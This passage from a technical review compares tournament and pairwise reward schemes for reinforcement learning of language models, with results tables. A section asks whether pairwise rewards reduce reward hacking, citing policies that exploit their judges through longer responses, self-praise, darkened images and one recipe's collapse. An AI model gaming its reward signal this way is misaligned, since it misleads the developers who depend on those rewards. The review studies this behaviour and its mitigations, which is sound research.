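Comparing all pairs is expensive when each response is a long record of searches and tool calls. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, rank each group with a seeded knockout instead. They compare every response with the greedy one, use the results as seeds so that strong responses don't meet early, and then run the knockout. This takes 2N − 2 comparisons, each in both orders. The reward depends only on the final rank, which is 0 for the winner:

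r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

They tested five ranking methods on travel planning, with groups of eight. The score is the win rate against plans from strong closed models.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Greedy response as the only opponent | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
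| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

With 250 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the test can't separate the best methods. All of them clearly improved the policy.

With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with scores for single responses stayed at 16.4%. However, the judge read only the final answer when scoring single responses, while in the tournament it also read the reasoning and tool calls. The final evaluation covered these steps too, so part of the gap may come from this difference in what the judge read. On writing tasks, which involve no tool calls, the tournament's lead was smaller but still substantial (80.3 against 73.6).

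Yang and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports and varied only the method of turning judgements into rewards. Every run used the same judge, criteria and data, with eight responses per prompt. Before this training, the model scored 32.13 on Deep Research Bench.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
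| Scores on each criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Scores on each criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockouts, points added up | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts, points added up | 46.33 | 55.04 |

GDPO is a variant of GRPO for rewards with several parts. After two epochs, it did as well with single-response scores as GRPO did with win rates over all pairs, so a large improvement didn't require comparisons.

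Running four knockouts among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, the same number as comparing every pair. The four knockouts scored about the same as all pairs after one epoch and 4.5 points higher after two. It is hard to attribute this gain to the tournament format because the results were erratic, with the three-knockout version going from the best score in the table to one of the lower ones. The same model judged both the training and the benchmark, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge would also score well on the benchmark.

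### Do pairwise rewards reduce reward hacking?

Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute Pairwise-RL's gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking (over-optimization), but they don't measure reward hacking separately. They argue that the reward flattens once a response is well ahead of the reference, so the policy gains little by exaggerating a feature that raises the judge's score. That argument also applies to a scalar model if the reward is σ(r(y) − r(y*)), but they don't report training a policy that way.

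Jia and colleagues measured two symptoms: response length and unnecessary explanation of the response's own merits. Responses from the scalar-trained base model averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of such explanation. Writing-Zero's averaged 1,292, including 58. The difference is large, but the two runs differed in judge, training data and algorithm. Running BRPO on the scalar model's scores, converted to +1 and −1 verdicts, would have shown how much the conversion contributed.

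Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control for image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. Their method uses each image's win rate over all pairs in the group as its reward. They attribute reward hacking to scalar scores that lie close together, because GRPO divides by their small standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences.

Win rates don't remove this problem, because GRPO rescales them too. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 give the same advantages as win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Converting scores to win rates changes the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the last score were 0.95, the third response would have an advantage of −0.41 with scores and +0.45 with win rates, and the top response's advantage would fall from 1.72 to 1.34. Win rates therefore limit how much the policy gains from one extreme score.

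As a control, Wang and colleagues kept the scalar model UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. UniGenBench measures how well images match their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a pairwise model | 69.46 |

Training on the raw scores made images unnaturally dark, and the conversion alone reduced this drift considerably. This supports the claim that relative rewards limit some reward hacking, although the evidence for the drift is a set of example images. On the benchmark, the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained. The other 5.1 came with the pairwise model, which differs from UnifiedReward in both its training and its inputs.

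Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, which lowered the score only to 67.92. This result is weak evidence about reward hacking, because hacking exploits consistent errors rather than random ones.

Language-model training has produced similar problems even with pairwise rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with a generative judge that compares each response with an anchor response. The judge's verdicts worked better than single-response scores, which used only about a quarter of the reward range, and better than preference logits, which gave almost the maximum reward for trivial differences. The judge still favoured longer responses, so the developers subtracted a length penalty. An early version of the recipe improved quickly and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final version kept improving throughout training.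 Human raters preferred Beam to the rival model GLM 5.2 in 56.3% of comparisons, close to the 56.5% that the developers' automatic evaluation had predicted.
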